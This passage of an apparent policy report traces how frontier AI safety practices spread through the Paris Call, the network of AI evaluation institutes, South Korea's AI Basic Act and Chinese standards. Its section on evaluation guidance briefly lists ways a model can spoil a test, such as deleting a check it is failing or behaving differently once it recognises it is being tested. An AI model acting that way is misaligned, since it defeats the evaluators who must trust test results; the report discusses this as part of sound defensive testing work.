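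The 2024 promise weakened for governments, much as the theory predicts. Companies' policies lasted better, partly because lawmakers had begun to rely on them. A company covered by the EU code or California's law now has a reason to keep its policy regardless of the next summit's topic.

### The Paris Call

Frontier safety returned to the agenda in the autumn of 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries, at first not including France, called on 21 September for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call.

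The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each, as Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer on the list. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

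The signatories credited the Seoul commitments by name with helping to lay the groundwork, but they did not repeat the thresholds. Stanciuc notes that they set no shared limits on risk. Developers promised to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Policymakers, researchers and developers all promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents.

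The Paris Call scores 5 on the fidelity scale, with one point each for mentioning mitigations, the two kinds of halting, the timing of evaluations and accountability without saying when they apply. For example, the Seoul text requires a company to stop if it cannot keep risk below a threshold, whereas the Paris Call requires only that it have a shutdown mechanism.

The signatories went beyond Seoul in one respect by committing to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. In Seoul, each company had set its own standard. The value of the new promise depends on what each country's authorities have done. Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety, and its regulators have few such standards to enforce.

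### Timing, wording and hosting

If summits caused governments to adopt the template, national texts should cluster in the months after them, but the best-documented ones do not. The British guidance preceded the Bletchley summit. The EU code appeared in July 2025 and California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 that September, five and seven months after a Paris summit that had turned to other subjects. The American change of direction in spring 2026 followed the announcement of Mythos, not the New Delhi declaration. The sample is small, and a slow effect of the Seoul summit would be hard to see because a law can take years to write. A summit does seem to give its host a deadline, though, since Britain had a reason to finish its guidance before its guests arrived.

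The evidence from wording is more favourable to the prediction, at least at first. Governments at Bletchley defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in" the most advanced models of the day. The definition in the Seoul commitments six months later is almost identical and includes the whole phrase. Such a long shared phrase is good evidence of copying, although Britain helped to organise both summits and may have reused its own draft.

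Later documents repeated Seoul's more distinctive phrases less often. The idea of an "intolerable" risk is missing from both the ministers' statement of the next day, which uses "severe" instead, and the Paris Call. By November 2026 the word "threshold" had also disappeared.

The spread also became uneven. Of the 27 countries whose ministers endorsed the Seoul statement, only five (Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) were on the Dutch government's list for the Paris Call. More may sign, since the declaration is open to new endorsements. But the pattern across the series is fairly clear, with 86 countries backing a text that contained no concrete commitments and nine backing the more demanding one.

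Hosting a summit is the weakest part of the case. It seems to have influenced what others discussed more than what the host government later did at home. Britain wrote the closest match to the developers' policies before it hosted a summit, and three years later it had still not legislated. India used its summit to promote other priorities. France hosted the Paris Call but was slow to back the September appeal. South Korea passed a binding AI law after its summit, but it is missing from the Paris Call's list of signatories, and its own regulatory tradition may explain the law better than the summit does.

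### Did the summits cause anything?

The summits may only have recorded what companies and a few governments had already decided, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, welcomed the commitments, she cited the Preparedness Framework her company had adopted the year before. Even at Bletchley, seven companies arrived with published safety policies, and in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), British ministers presented those policies as a response to their guidance.

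To tell whether the Seoul summit prompted signatories to publish safety frameworks or merely recorded their existing plans, we can look at those that had no framework beforehand. Seventeen of the twenty signatories had none at the time of the summit, and nine of those seventeen later published one, most of them probably within weeks of the deadline. If the summit had merely recorded existing plans, the publication dates should have been more scattered. METR's index also lists no publishers outside the signatories.

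Neither fact proves that the promise led companies to publish. Companies that already meant to publish had the most reason to sign, and some may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act anyway. Drafts from before May 2024 would show which companies had started without the summit. Still, the bunching of publications around the deadline is hard to explain if the promise made no difference, and the promise seems to have affected at least when companies published.

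The same test gives the opposite result for governments. Most of the ministers in Seoul came from countries with no thresholds for frontier AI, and they gave themselves nine months to develop proposals. Britain already had guidance on thresholds, and the summit did not bring the others to that point by the deadline. A national text would be evidence of a delayed effect if it cited the Seoul commitments for its thresholds, or if it kept most of the template but left out elicitation, as the Seoul text does.

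## What does belonging to the network of safety institutes predict?

The summits brought ministers together for a few days, and the subject changed each time. Technical staff from nine countries and the European Union, many of whom work for safety institutes, have met in a smaller group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). People who do the same job and exchange information about it may start doing it the same way, whatever their ministers sign. If so, membership of the network should help predict which of the developers' practices a government adopts.

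### Why members should grow alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed three pressures to explain why organisations in the same field so often look alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson review them in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (2017). Coercive pressure comes from someone with power over an organisation, such as a state that can punish it or a large customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads an organisation to imitate one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from shared ideas of proper conduct, often spread by members of a profession who carry the same training and values from one employer to another. Mimetic and normative pressure together cover roughly what diffusion researchers call emulation of peers.

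DiMaggio and Powell's argument carries over fairly easily to AI safety institutes. A new institute that has never tested a frontier model has good reason to imitate an older one, and its staff probably come from the same small research field as their colleagues abroad. Both pressures act on technical staff, but ministers and legislatures, who do not belong to the network, decide whether to stop a company from training a model. We should therefore expect members to come to share testing methods and professional norms, but conditions for halting development to transfer much less.

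Research on other networks partly supports this. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* explains that national regulators often form informal groups where no treaty exists, and use them to exchange ideas and negotiate common standards. *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (Bach and Newman, 2010) studied insider trading rules in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt such rules, and members of the international organisation of securities regulators were more likely to enforce them afterwards.

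On that evidence, a government gets a policy from a powerful partner, and the network helps it put the policy into practice. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a securities regulator can take a trader to court, whereas most safety institutes have no law to enforce, and the closest they come to enforcement is competent testing.

Shared documents can also hide different practices. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations under pressure to conform sometimes adopt the expected structure but carry on working as before, which they called decoupling. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study in which British public bodies complied widely with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice. Governments could similarly all have safety institutes that do quite different things.

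### The institute spreads from Britain

The institute model is itself a case of transfer. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace it to a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan established one in February 2024. By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had a comparable body. Araujo and colleagues thought the institute was perhaps the first institutional model of AI governance that different governments had adopted "in a similarly shaped way".

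| Jurisdiction | Funding, as known in 2024 | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million until 2030 | Evaluations, research, international coordination |
| United States | $10 million for 2024/25 | Evaluations, standards |
| Japan | Unclear | Evaluations, standards |
| European Union | €46.5 million to set up | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations |
| Singapore | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Research |
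| Canada | C$50 million | Evaluations |
| France | Unclear | Research and innovation, evaluations |

The funding figures cover different periods, which makes some gaps look larger than they are. If Britain spread its £100 million evenly over seven years, it would spend about £14 million a year, which is more than the American budget but not ten times more.

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the first wave. All three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. Their work centred on safety tests, and they had no regulatory powers. The other four match this description less closely. The EU's AI Office regulates the whole European market, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and France put more weight on innovation. Canada's institute looked similar to the first wave but had published almost nothing.

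Mimetic pressure probably best explains the first wave. Governments faced a technology they did not understand, and Britain had a working example, dozens of researchers and a summit at which to present it. There is no sign that anyone forced the United States or Japan to follow. But imitation cannot explain all seven bodies, because the EU began designing its institution in 2021, before the British institute existed. Araujo and colleagues did not try to explain why the model spread.

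First-wave institutes had no regulatory powers, so they could test a model and find it dangerous but could not keep it off the market. Governments that set up these institutes therefore borrowed the developer template's tests but not the consequences it attaches to the results.

Close ties to industry may have helped developers' methods reach the institutes. Critics saw these ties as a threat to the institutes' impartiality, while Araujo and colleagues also called them productive. Both could be true, since an official who learns to test models from the companies that make them will learn quickly but may also adopt the companies' idea of an adequate test.

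### From safety to measurement

The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding statement lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The members said they aimed to advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to minimise harm.

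The network's membership is still the same, but its name and purpose have changed. By the end of 2025 the British institute had replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines for improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. That December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network also dropped "Safety" from its name (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

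Not all the other institutes followed. In July 2026 Singapore and Canada still had an "AI Safety Institute". The French member is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, but France had never emphasised safety as Britain did, and in 2024 its body was called the AI Evaluation Center. The two best-known institutes therefore changed the network's vocabulary more than their partners' names. That counts a little against strong mimetic pressure, although an established organisation may decide that a new name isn't worth the trouble.

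American preferences could explain the network's change of purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network and says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", without listing safety as an aim. The order of events is consistent with the strongest member leading and the rest adjusting, but Britain had also dropped "Safety" from its institute's name, and there is no record of an American demand.

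Membership also has not stopped one member's government from trying to limit another member's access to new models. In September 2026, while Britain was coordinating the network, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute.

### What the members agreed on

Members have made the most progress on how to test a model. In February 2026 they published eight areas of consensus, which *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out. They agreed that evaluators should state the purpose of a test in advance, make it repeatable, report how uncertain the result is, and consider whether safeguards work differently in other languages. The first full guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It is for evaluators from outside the developer and covers tests that a computer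 can grade.

The most detailed part concerns elicitation. Evaluators should try different instructions and settings to draw out what a model can do, but too much tuning can fit the prompt to the quirks of particular questions. To avoid this, they should divide the questions into three sets that do not overlap. With 200 virology questions, for instance, an evaluator might use 4 to try things out by hand, 146 to tune the prompts and settings, and the last 50 only for the final score.

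Without the separation, an evaluator can overstate a model's ability. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Each score would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If chance affected each prompt's score independently, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 63% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about 13 points, and the same prompt would score about 50% on fresh questions.

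The guidance also covers ways a model can spoil a test, such as searching for the answers online, deleting a check that it is failing, or behaving differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. Evaluators should keep full logs and read some of them, record whether the model's safeguards were on, and compare a sample of an automatic grader's marks with human ones.

The drafters cite their sources, so the borrowing is unusually easy to trace. They built mainly on a NIST draft that was open for public comment until the end of March 2026. They also drew on AISI's elicitation protocol, British and Singaporean testing software, and a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications. They cite METR on testing agents and the EU code on what makes an evaluation valid. The result is a hybrid, and the evidence of borrowing is far better than for the British guidance of 2023. The drafters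 note that they use "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation". The developer template and British work also use "elicitation", so the American draft supplied much of the content but not all of the terms.

However, the guidance scores only 4 out of 18 on the fidelity scale. It earns 2 points for elicitation and 1 each for mentioning safeguards and outside evaluation. A stricter reader would give elicitation 1 point, since the guidance requires evaluators to draw out only as much ability as their purpose requires. It contains no capability thresholds, rules on weight security, schedule for testing a model during development, or conditions for halting development or deployment. The low score is not a failure, because the guidance is a testing manual, but it does show that the members chose to work on the testing part of the template.

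Elicitation was also the only element missing from the companies' Seoul commitments. A government that drew on both texts could include all nine elements without reading any company policy. A national text that includes elicitation may therefore still have taken its thresholds from the Seoul commitments.

Even on testing, the agreement doesn't cover everything needed to apply a threshold. The guidance excludes the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, and studies of "human uplift", which measure how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on that kind of help, so an evaluator could follow all of the guidance and still not know whether a model had crossed it.

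Statistical uncertainty is also a problem. A model that answers half of 50 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%. If a developer had set its threshold at 50%, two institutes using identical methods could easily get results on opposite sides of it. Under the guidance, they report the interval, but someone else must decide how to act on it.

In February the members also left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", accounts of how a measured ability could lead to real harm. Without such an account, it is hard to justify requiring safeguards at one score but not at a lower one. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers by members on three of the five questions left open in February, but not on risk models. The French paper comes closest to the reasoning behind a threshold, because it recommends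 that evaluators with limited resources first establish what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step.

It is harder to establish whether the institutes follow their own guidance. Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that decoupled organisations will avoid inspection, so if an institute published its logs, that would be some evidence that it does. But the Canadian paper argues for as much transparency as possible except for sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons or cyberattacks. The exception is sensible, but it means outsiders can check the least in these areas, where the developer template matters most.

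### China has a counterpart but no seat

China is a useful comparison because it has something like a safety institute and has never belonged to the network. The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose Chinese name puts development before safety, appeared in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association's representatives described it as China's version of an AI safety institute.

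The association resembles the British institute mostly in its role abroad. It brings together existing bodies, with Tsinghua University at the centre, and represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. As of June 2025 it did not test models itself and showed few signs of taking on domestic work. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. An earlier Chinese AI Safety Network had weaker links to the state, according to Araujo and colleagues, and there was no public news of any activity.

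Several of the association's members have tested models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It would therefore be a little unfair to call the association a case of decoupling, which means having the form of an institute without the practice. Some of the tests resemble foreign ones, such as checking whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues found the quality of the work hard to judge.

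So a country can adopt both the institutional label and this kind of testing without joining the network. Singer and colleagues take the case as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread without formal international institutions. They trace the association to a group of well-connected Chinese experts, some of whom had attended the Bletchley summit or signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

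That conclusion is right about membership but goes too far if it means that foreign institutions made no difference. The network may have influenced China even though China was outside it. The association's main purpose was to talk to the institutes, and Singer and colleagues themselves think the Chinese government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. Without institutes abroad, China would have had less reason to create a counterpart.

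For the same reason, China is a poor control group. It attended the Bletchley summit, its scientists read the same research as those in member countries, and its officials may have come to worry about chemical weapons independently. Similar tests in China and Britain therefore cannot show how much the network adds for its members, but they do show that testing for dangerous abilities is too common to be a sign of membership. A distinctive procedure, such as the three-way division of questions, would be a better sign, particularly if members began using it soon after July 2026 and China did not.

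### The members were already interested

Another problem with comparing members to other countries is that governments that join may already differ from those that don't. Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, point out that understanding what happens inside a network requires knowing why governments join it. Suppose that ten governments care about frontier AI and ten do not, and that eight of the first group and two of the second would adopt rigorous testing whether or not they joined a network. If only the first group joins, members will adopt testing four times as often as non-members, even if the network has no effect.

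Most of the similarity among the network's members in 2024 was a reason for forming the network rather than a result of it. When the network launched, seven of its ten members already had an institute or something close to one, and members were building on a statement of intent on AI safety science from the Seoul summit six months earlier. Canada had announced the money for its institute in April 2024, before the network existed and about six weeks before its partnership with Britain on AI safety science.

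However, selection cannot easily explain which elements the network carried. Britain's 2023 guidance scored full marks for both kinds of halting and only one point for elicitation. If members had simply brought their existing interests with them, we would expect some trace of halting in a network that Britain coordinates. Instead, the network's first guidance covers elicitation thoroughly and does not mention halting. This fits the theory's prediction, because technical staff had the authority to agree on elicitation but not on halting. It does not prove the prediction, since American reluctance or Britain's own loss of interest in binding rules would have produced the same result.

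It is also evidence of what the network has produced, not of a change in any member's policy. The guidance has existed only since July 2026, and national rules take longer than that to write. The most informative cases will be Australia, Kenya and South Korea, which joined in November 2024 although Araujo and colleagues had counted no institute in any of them the month before. They may already have been planning institutes, but they had the least testing practice of their own. If their evaluators now work like the British and American ones, the network is a more plausible explanation than it would be for Canada or Japan.

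## What do domestic regulatory traditions predict, and do South Korea and China bear it out?

South Korea has a binding law on frontier AI, while Britain, which coordinates the network, has none. Membership of the network cannot explain this difference, but the way each country usually regulates might. A regulatory tradition is the set of agencies and instruments a government normally uses, such as licences, technical standards or ministerial orders. If traditions matter most, officials who borrow an idea from abroad will rework it to fit the instruments they already have.

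### What habit should do to a borrowed policy

The legal form of a country's AI rules should then resemble that of its earlier rules for other technologies. An element of the developer template should survive if an existing legal instrument can implement it, and drop out if it requires a power or agency the state lacks. A ministry that already collects reports from companies can easily collect one more, but it will find it much harder to stop a company from training a model if it has never supervised research inside a company.

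Rose's 1993 book on lesson-drawing gives reasons to expect this. According to Rose, a programme transfers more easily when it has few unique features, when other institutions can stand in for those that run it at home, and when the borrower has similar resources. Transfer is also easier when the programme has a simple chain of cause and effect, requires only a small change, and suits the borrower's values. A duty to manage and report on risks fits these conditions much better than the developer template, which fits several of them badly. The template's tests need specialists whom few governments employ, the link between a test score and a catastrophe is complex, and halting training is a large change.

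Scholars of policy translation go further than Rose. In a 1996 essay on how ideas travel, Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges described how people turn an idea into something portable, such as a text, which others then turn into a practice that makes sense where they are. The idea changes at each step, so translation scholars doubt that a programme ever arrives unchanged. Their view fits the developer template, which twelve companies had already each worded differently.

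This prediction is easy to confirm wrongly, because almost any outcome can look traditional in hindsight. It would have failed, though, if South Korea's ministry had let companies choose their own thresholds, as California did, or if China's regulators had created a duty unrelated to their usual instruments of registration, technical standards and emergency planning.

### South Korea's duties for high-performance AI

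South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also known in English as the AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the AI industry or regulates particular uses, such as hiring and medical devices, but Article 32 covers the most powerful systems. The article, as translated in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), requires a company with such a system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle. The company must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results of these measures to the Minister of Science and ICT.

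A presidential decree determines which systems the article covers. A system must meet three conditions, according to *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* by the law firm ZwillGen. Its training must have used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in total, it must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must pose a risk of broadly and significantly affecting human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

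The ministry fills in the details through a notice. It had a first version ready in September 2025, described in the law firm Baker Botts's *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, and was consulting on a new draft in August 2026, seven months after the duties took effect. The later draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but lets companies leave out computation that did not substantially improve the system. It also adds a requirement that companies report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, then send further reports with deadlines of 7 and 15 days. BSA, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, describes these details in its submission *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic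 Act* (2026).

Penalties are light. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation or suspend a service. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible beside the cost of training a model of this size. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the ministry will fine only companies that ignore an order, and none during a grace period of at least a year. The ministry will not investigate companies in that period either, though Park notes an exception for serious cases such as loss of life. The suspension power is probably the stronger threat, and the ministry can use it against a service that endangers safety, according to the law firm Cooley.

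### Two failed bills and a revoked order

The law's foreign sources are unusually visible. Park, a law professor who in 2021 advised the ministry against following the EU's approach, describes the Act as a less stringent version of the EU's AI Act. The ministry says its guidance for high-impact AI, the category that covers hiring and medical devices, draws on the EU law, a risk framework from NIST and a guideline from South Korea's own telecommunications standards body. It has also said it will revise its guideline on impact assessments to match the EU's template once that exists.

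Korean legislators wrote "high-risk AI", as in the EU, until late 2024, when they switched to "high-impact AI", the term in Canada's proposed AI and Data Act. The Canadian bill expired eleven days after the National Assembly passed the Korean one.

For Article 32, Park points to the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and partly to California's Senate Bill 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The ministry chose a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Senate Bill 1047 and in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their largest models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25, a tenth of that. Since the ministry followed the EU on much else, its choice of the higher figure is fairly good evidence that it looked to the United States here.

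South Korea drew on two bills that never became law and chose the same figure as Biden's order, which President Trump had revoked by the time the decree took effect. For these parts of the law, there was no working programme of the kind that Rose's policymakers study.

The developers' own policies are harder to find in the text, but Korean state researchers knew about such practices. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024), a report from the state research institute ETRI, compares what Korean and foreign experts thought of practices that companies might use to reduce the risks of highly capable AI, including tests for dangerous capabilities, gradual scaling and pauses in training. It also describes a sequence in which companies try out practices, governments put the best of them into guidelines and standards, and legislators turn them into law. ETRI later published the official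 safety guideline for Article 32 jointly with the ministry.

Article 32 shows little sign that South Korea used the knowledge it had. It does not require a company to decide in advance what would be too dangerous or to stop when its safeguards are not ready. The phrase about assessing risk across the life cycle also appears in the Seoul commitments, which South Korea helped arrange seven months before the Act passed. But "life cycle" is a common term in risk management, and the EU's AI Act uses it too.

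The dates rule out developers as the source of the law as a whole. The government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, and a parliamentary subcommittee approved an early consolidated bill in February 2023, seven months before Anthropic published its policy. The frontier provision could still have been added later. The bill's drafts would show when Article 32 was added and whether it ever included a tested threshold.

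### What changes when compute replaces a tested capability

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and an official can check it without access to the model. A compute threshold also doesn't require anyone to design a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons. South Korea established its safety institute only in November 2024, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, so a threshold that required no testing staff must have been convenient.

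However, compute measures how much work went into training a model, which may not match what the model can do. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens uses about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the Korean threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would use 1.02 × 10^26 and cross the threshold, although the model would be almost equally capable. If developers find ways to train an equally capable model with a quarter of the computation, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations will need 5 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold with the same dangerous abilities.

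The decree's other two conditions do not solve this problem, because they can only remove systems from the law's scope.

| System | Under the Korean decree | Under the developer template |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 operations, dangerous | Covered, if it is also state of the art | Further safeguards |
| Above 10^26 operations, not dangerous | Not covered | Tests, but no further safeguards |
| Below 10^26 operations, dangerous | Not covered | Further safeguards |
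| Below 10^26 operations, not dangerous | Not covered | Tests, but no further safeguards |

The third row is the main loss, but the second row has a less obvious problem. Whether the law covers a system depends on how risky it is, yet assessing that risk is one of the duties the law imposes. A developer could conclude that its model is not risky enough to qualify, and so never submit the assessment that would let the ministry disagree.

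Testing also has a different role in South Korea. Under OpenAI's policy, a test result determines which safeguards the company must have. In South Korea, the compute figure helps determine which companies must assess their systems at all, and the Act doesn't tie specific safeguards to specific findings. The EU uses both methods. Its law uses a compute figure to identify the models that need closer attention, and under its code companies are then expected to define risk tiers based on what those models can do. South Korea adopted something like the first step without the second. Its officials do have ready access to the EU's version of the second step, since the Korean safety institute announced a Korean-language guide to the code in *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (AISI, 2026).

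A cumulative count can also move the duty from one company to another. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a second fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26. If the ministry considered the modification substantial and the system met the other conditions, the August draft would place every duty under Article 32 on the second company and none on the first. BSA objects that the second company would have to account for the whole model without being able to examine the original training data or test results. The objection is fair, and a capability threshold would not fully resolve it, but testing the model's capabilities would at least show whether the second company had made it more dangerous.

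There is already some confusion about which models meet the criteria. The government said in January 2026 that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met them. Park calls such forecasts speculative but cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26, both well over the compute threshold. Either the government disagreed with the estimates or it thought these models failed one of the other conditions, in which case judgement already matters more than the threshold.

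### The "most basic level of global consensus"

Officials presented the frontier provisions as a world first. But two days before the law took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the government was not boasting about being first. Jie quotes him as saying, "We’re approaching this from the most basic level of global consensus."

The remark accurately describes Article 32. The summits had produced agreement that developers should assess and reduce serious risks, but no agreement on specific thresholds, and the Act contains no capability thresholds. The remark is also consistent with emulation of peers. But an official defending a new law to reporters has good reason to call it uncontroversial, so the remark is weak evidence of why legislators passed the law.

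Critics disagree about whether the law does too much or too little. ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, called the compute threshold blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and objected to reporting duties that focus on process rather than performance. Park adds that recent models gain much of their ability from computation they do while answering, which a count of training compute misses. Both criticisms suggest testing what a model can do, as the developers' policies do.

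Civil society groups think the ministry conceded too much. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports complaints that the decree covered too few systems and that penalties would come too late. In the joint statement *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, several Korean groups called the approach biased towards industry. The groups were mostly concerned with surveillance and other high-impact uses, but the complaint about late penalties also applies to frontier AI.

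Kim told critics that the Act had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion, not because it was perfect. In December 2024, the chair of the parliamentary committee on legislation had likewise urged members to pass the bill and repair it later. This is a reasonable defence of an early law, but a weaker defence of a threshold that may soon be obsolete. The ministry seems to accept some of the criticism. In March 2026 it set up a working group to improve the Act, and according to BSA the group will consider whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate criterion.

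BSA wants the ministry to withhold its notice until that group has finished. It also argues that 24 hours is too short for a first incident report and out of step with the EU and California. But California does require a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the objection is not very convincing for those incidents. It is more convincing where the draft refers to fundamental rights, which in South Korea's constitution include privacy and property.

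### How much of the Korean law is habit?

The Ministry of Science and ICT inherited its AI division from a communications ministry that had begun as a postal agency. Park traces how that agency extended its authority from telephone networks to internet services, digital platforms and finally AI. Park thinks the ministry chose a law covering every sector partly to gain authority at the expense of rival ministries. This motive is harder to check than the institutional history, and Park opposed the choice and has since worked on amendments to the law. The ministry says it kept regulation to the necessary minimum.

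The telecommunications tradition shows most clearly in whom the law protects. Suppose one company develops software for screening job applicants, a second resells it, and a third uses it to reject a candidate. Under the EU's law, the developer and the hiring company both have duties meant to protect the candidate. As the Korean ministry interprets its Act, the developer and the reseller have duties meant to protect the "user", which is the hiring company. Protecting the user makes sense when users are telephone customers who depend on a powerful network operator, but much less sense when the user is a large employer buying software from a start-up.

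Article 32 shows less of this influence. Park found that the ministry changed the article little when it rewrote other parts of the law through decrees and guidelines, because so few companies would have to comply. The article does follow the same form as the rest of the system, in which an act sets the principle, a decree sets the numerical threshold, a notice sets the method, and orders come before fines. The decree sets numerical thresholds elsewhere too, requiring a foreign company to appoint a local representative if it has, for example, an annual turnover of one trillion won or a million Korean users.

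Habit explains the form of the Korean law fairly well and helps explain why officials wanted a numerical threshold, but not why they chose 10^26 rather than 10^25. Nor was a binding law inevitable. The government's 2019 strategy had promised to allow new AI first and regulate later, and the ministry tried to write that principle into the bill. Legislators removed it after civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed it. American software companies also lobbied the ministry, which weighed their views with trade and access to American technology in mind. Domestic politics had much to do with how strictly the state would use the instruments its regulatory tradition supplied.

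### What the Chinese state has written

China has no single AI law. Its authorities usually regulate one application at a time and add technical standards, many of them from a committee known as TC260. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (James Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the texts most relevant to frontier AI. The last two rows of the table list texts that the state did not issue, although a state-backed industry alliance organised the first round of company pledges.

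| Text | Status | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding regulation | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Registration and a security assessment before release |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024, revised September 2025 | State guidance | A risk grade that depends on use, scale and level of intelligence | General governance and technical measures |
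| Generative AI security standard, April 2025 | Recommended state standard | A plan to offer a model to the public | Documents, and tests for 31 risks |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | State guidance | An incident at one of four levels of severity | Containment, reporting and review |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Proposal from a laboratory and a social enterprise | A model approaches a yellow line or crosses a red one | More protection and oversight, then possible limits on development or release |
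| Company safety commitments, December 2024 and July 2025 | Voluntary pledges | Mainly public release | Safety assessments, followed by continued testing |

The Interim Measures are the only binding text in the table, and they mainly concern model output. A provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. The security standard sets tests for these aims, with numerical pass marks. The 31 risks it lists cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability.

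An earlier draft of that standard, issued by TC260 in February 2024, also told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, naming AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps to make biological or chemical weapons. These risks were close to those in the developers' policies, which were then a few months old. The 2025 standard returned to the usual categories. There is no public explanation for the change, but regulatory tradition would predict it, because the registration system already had methods for checking content and none for measuring how much a model helps someone make a weapon.

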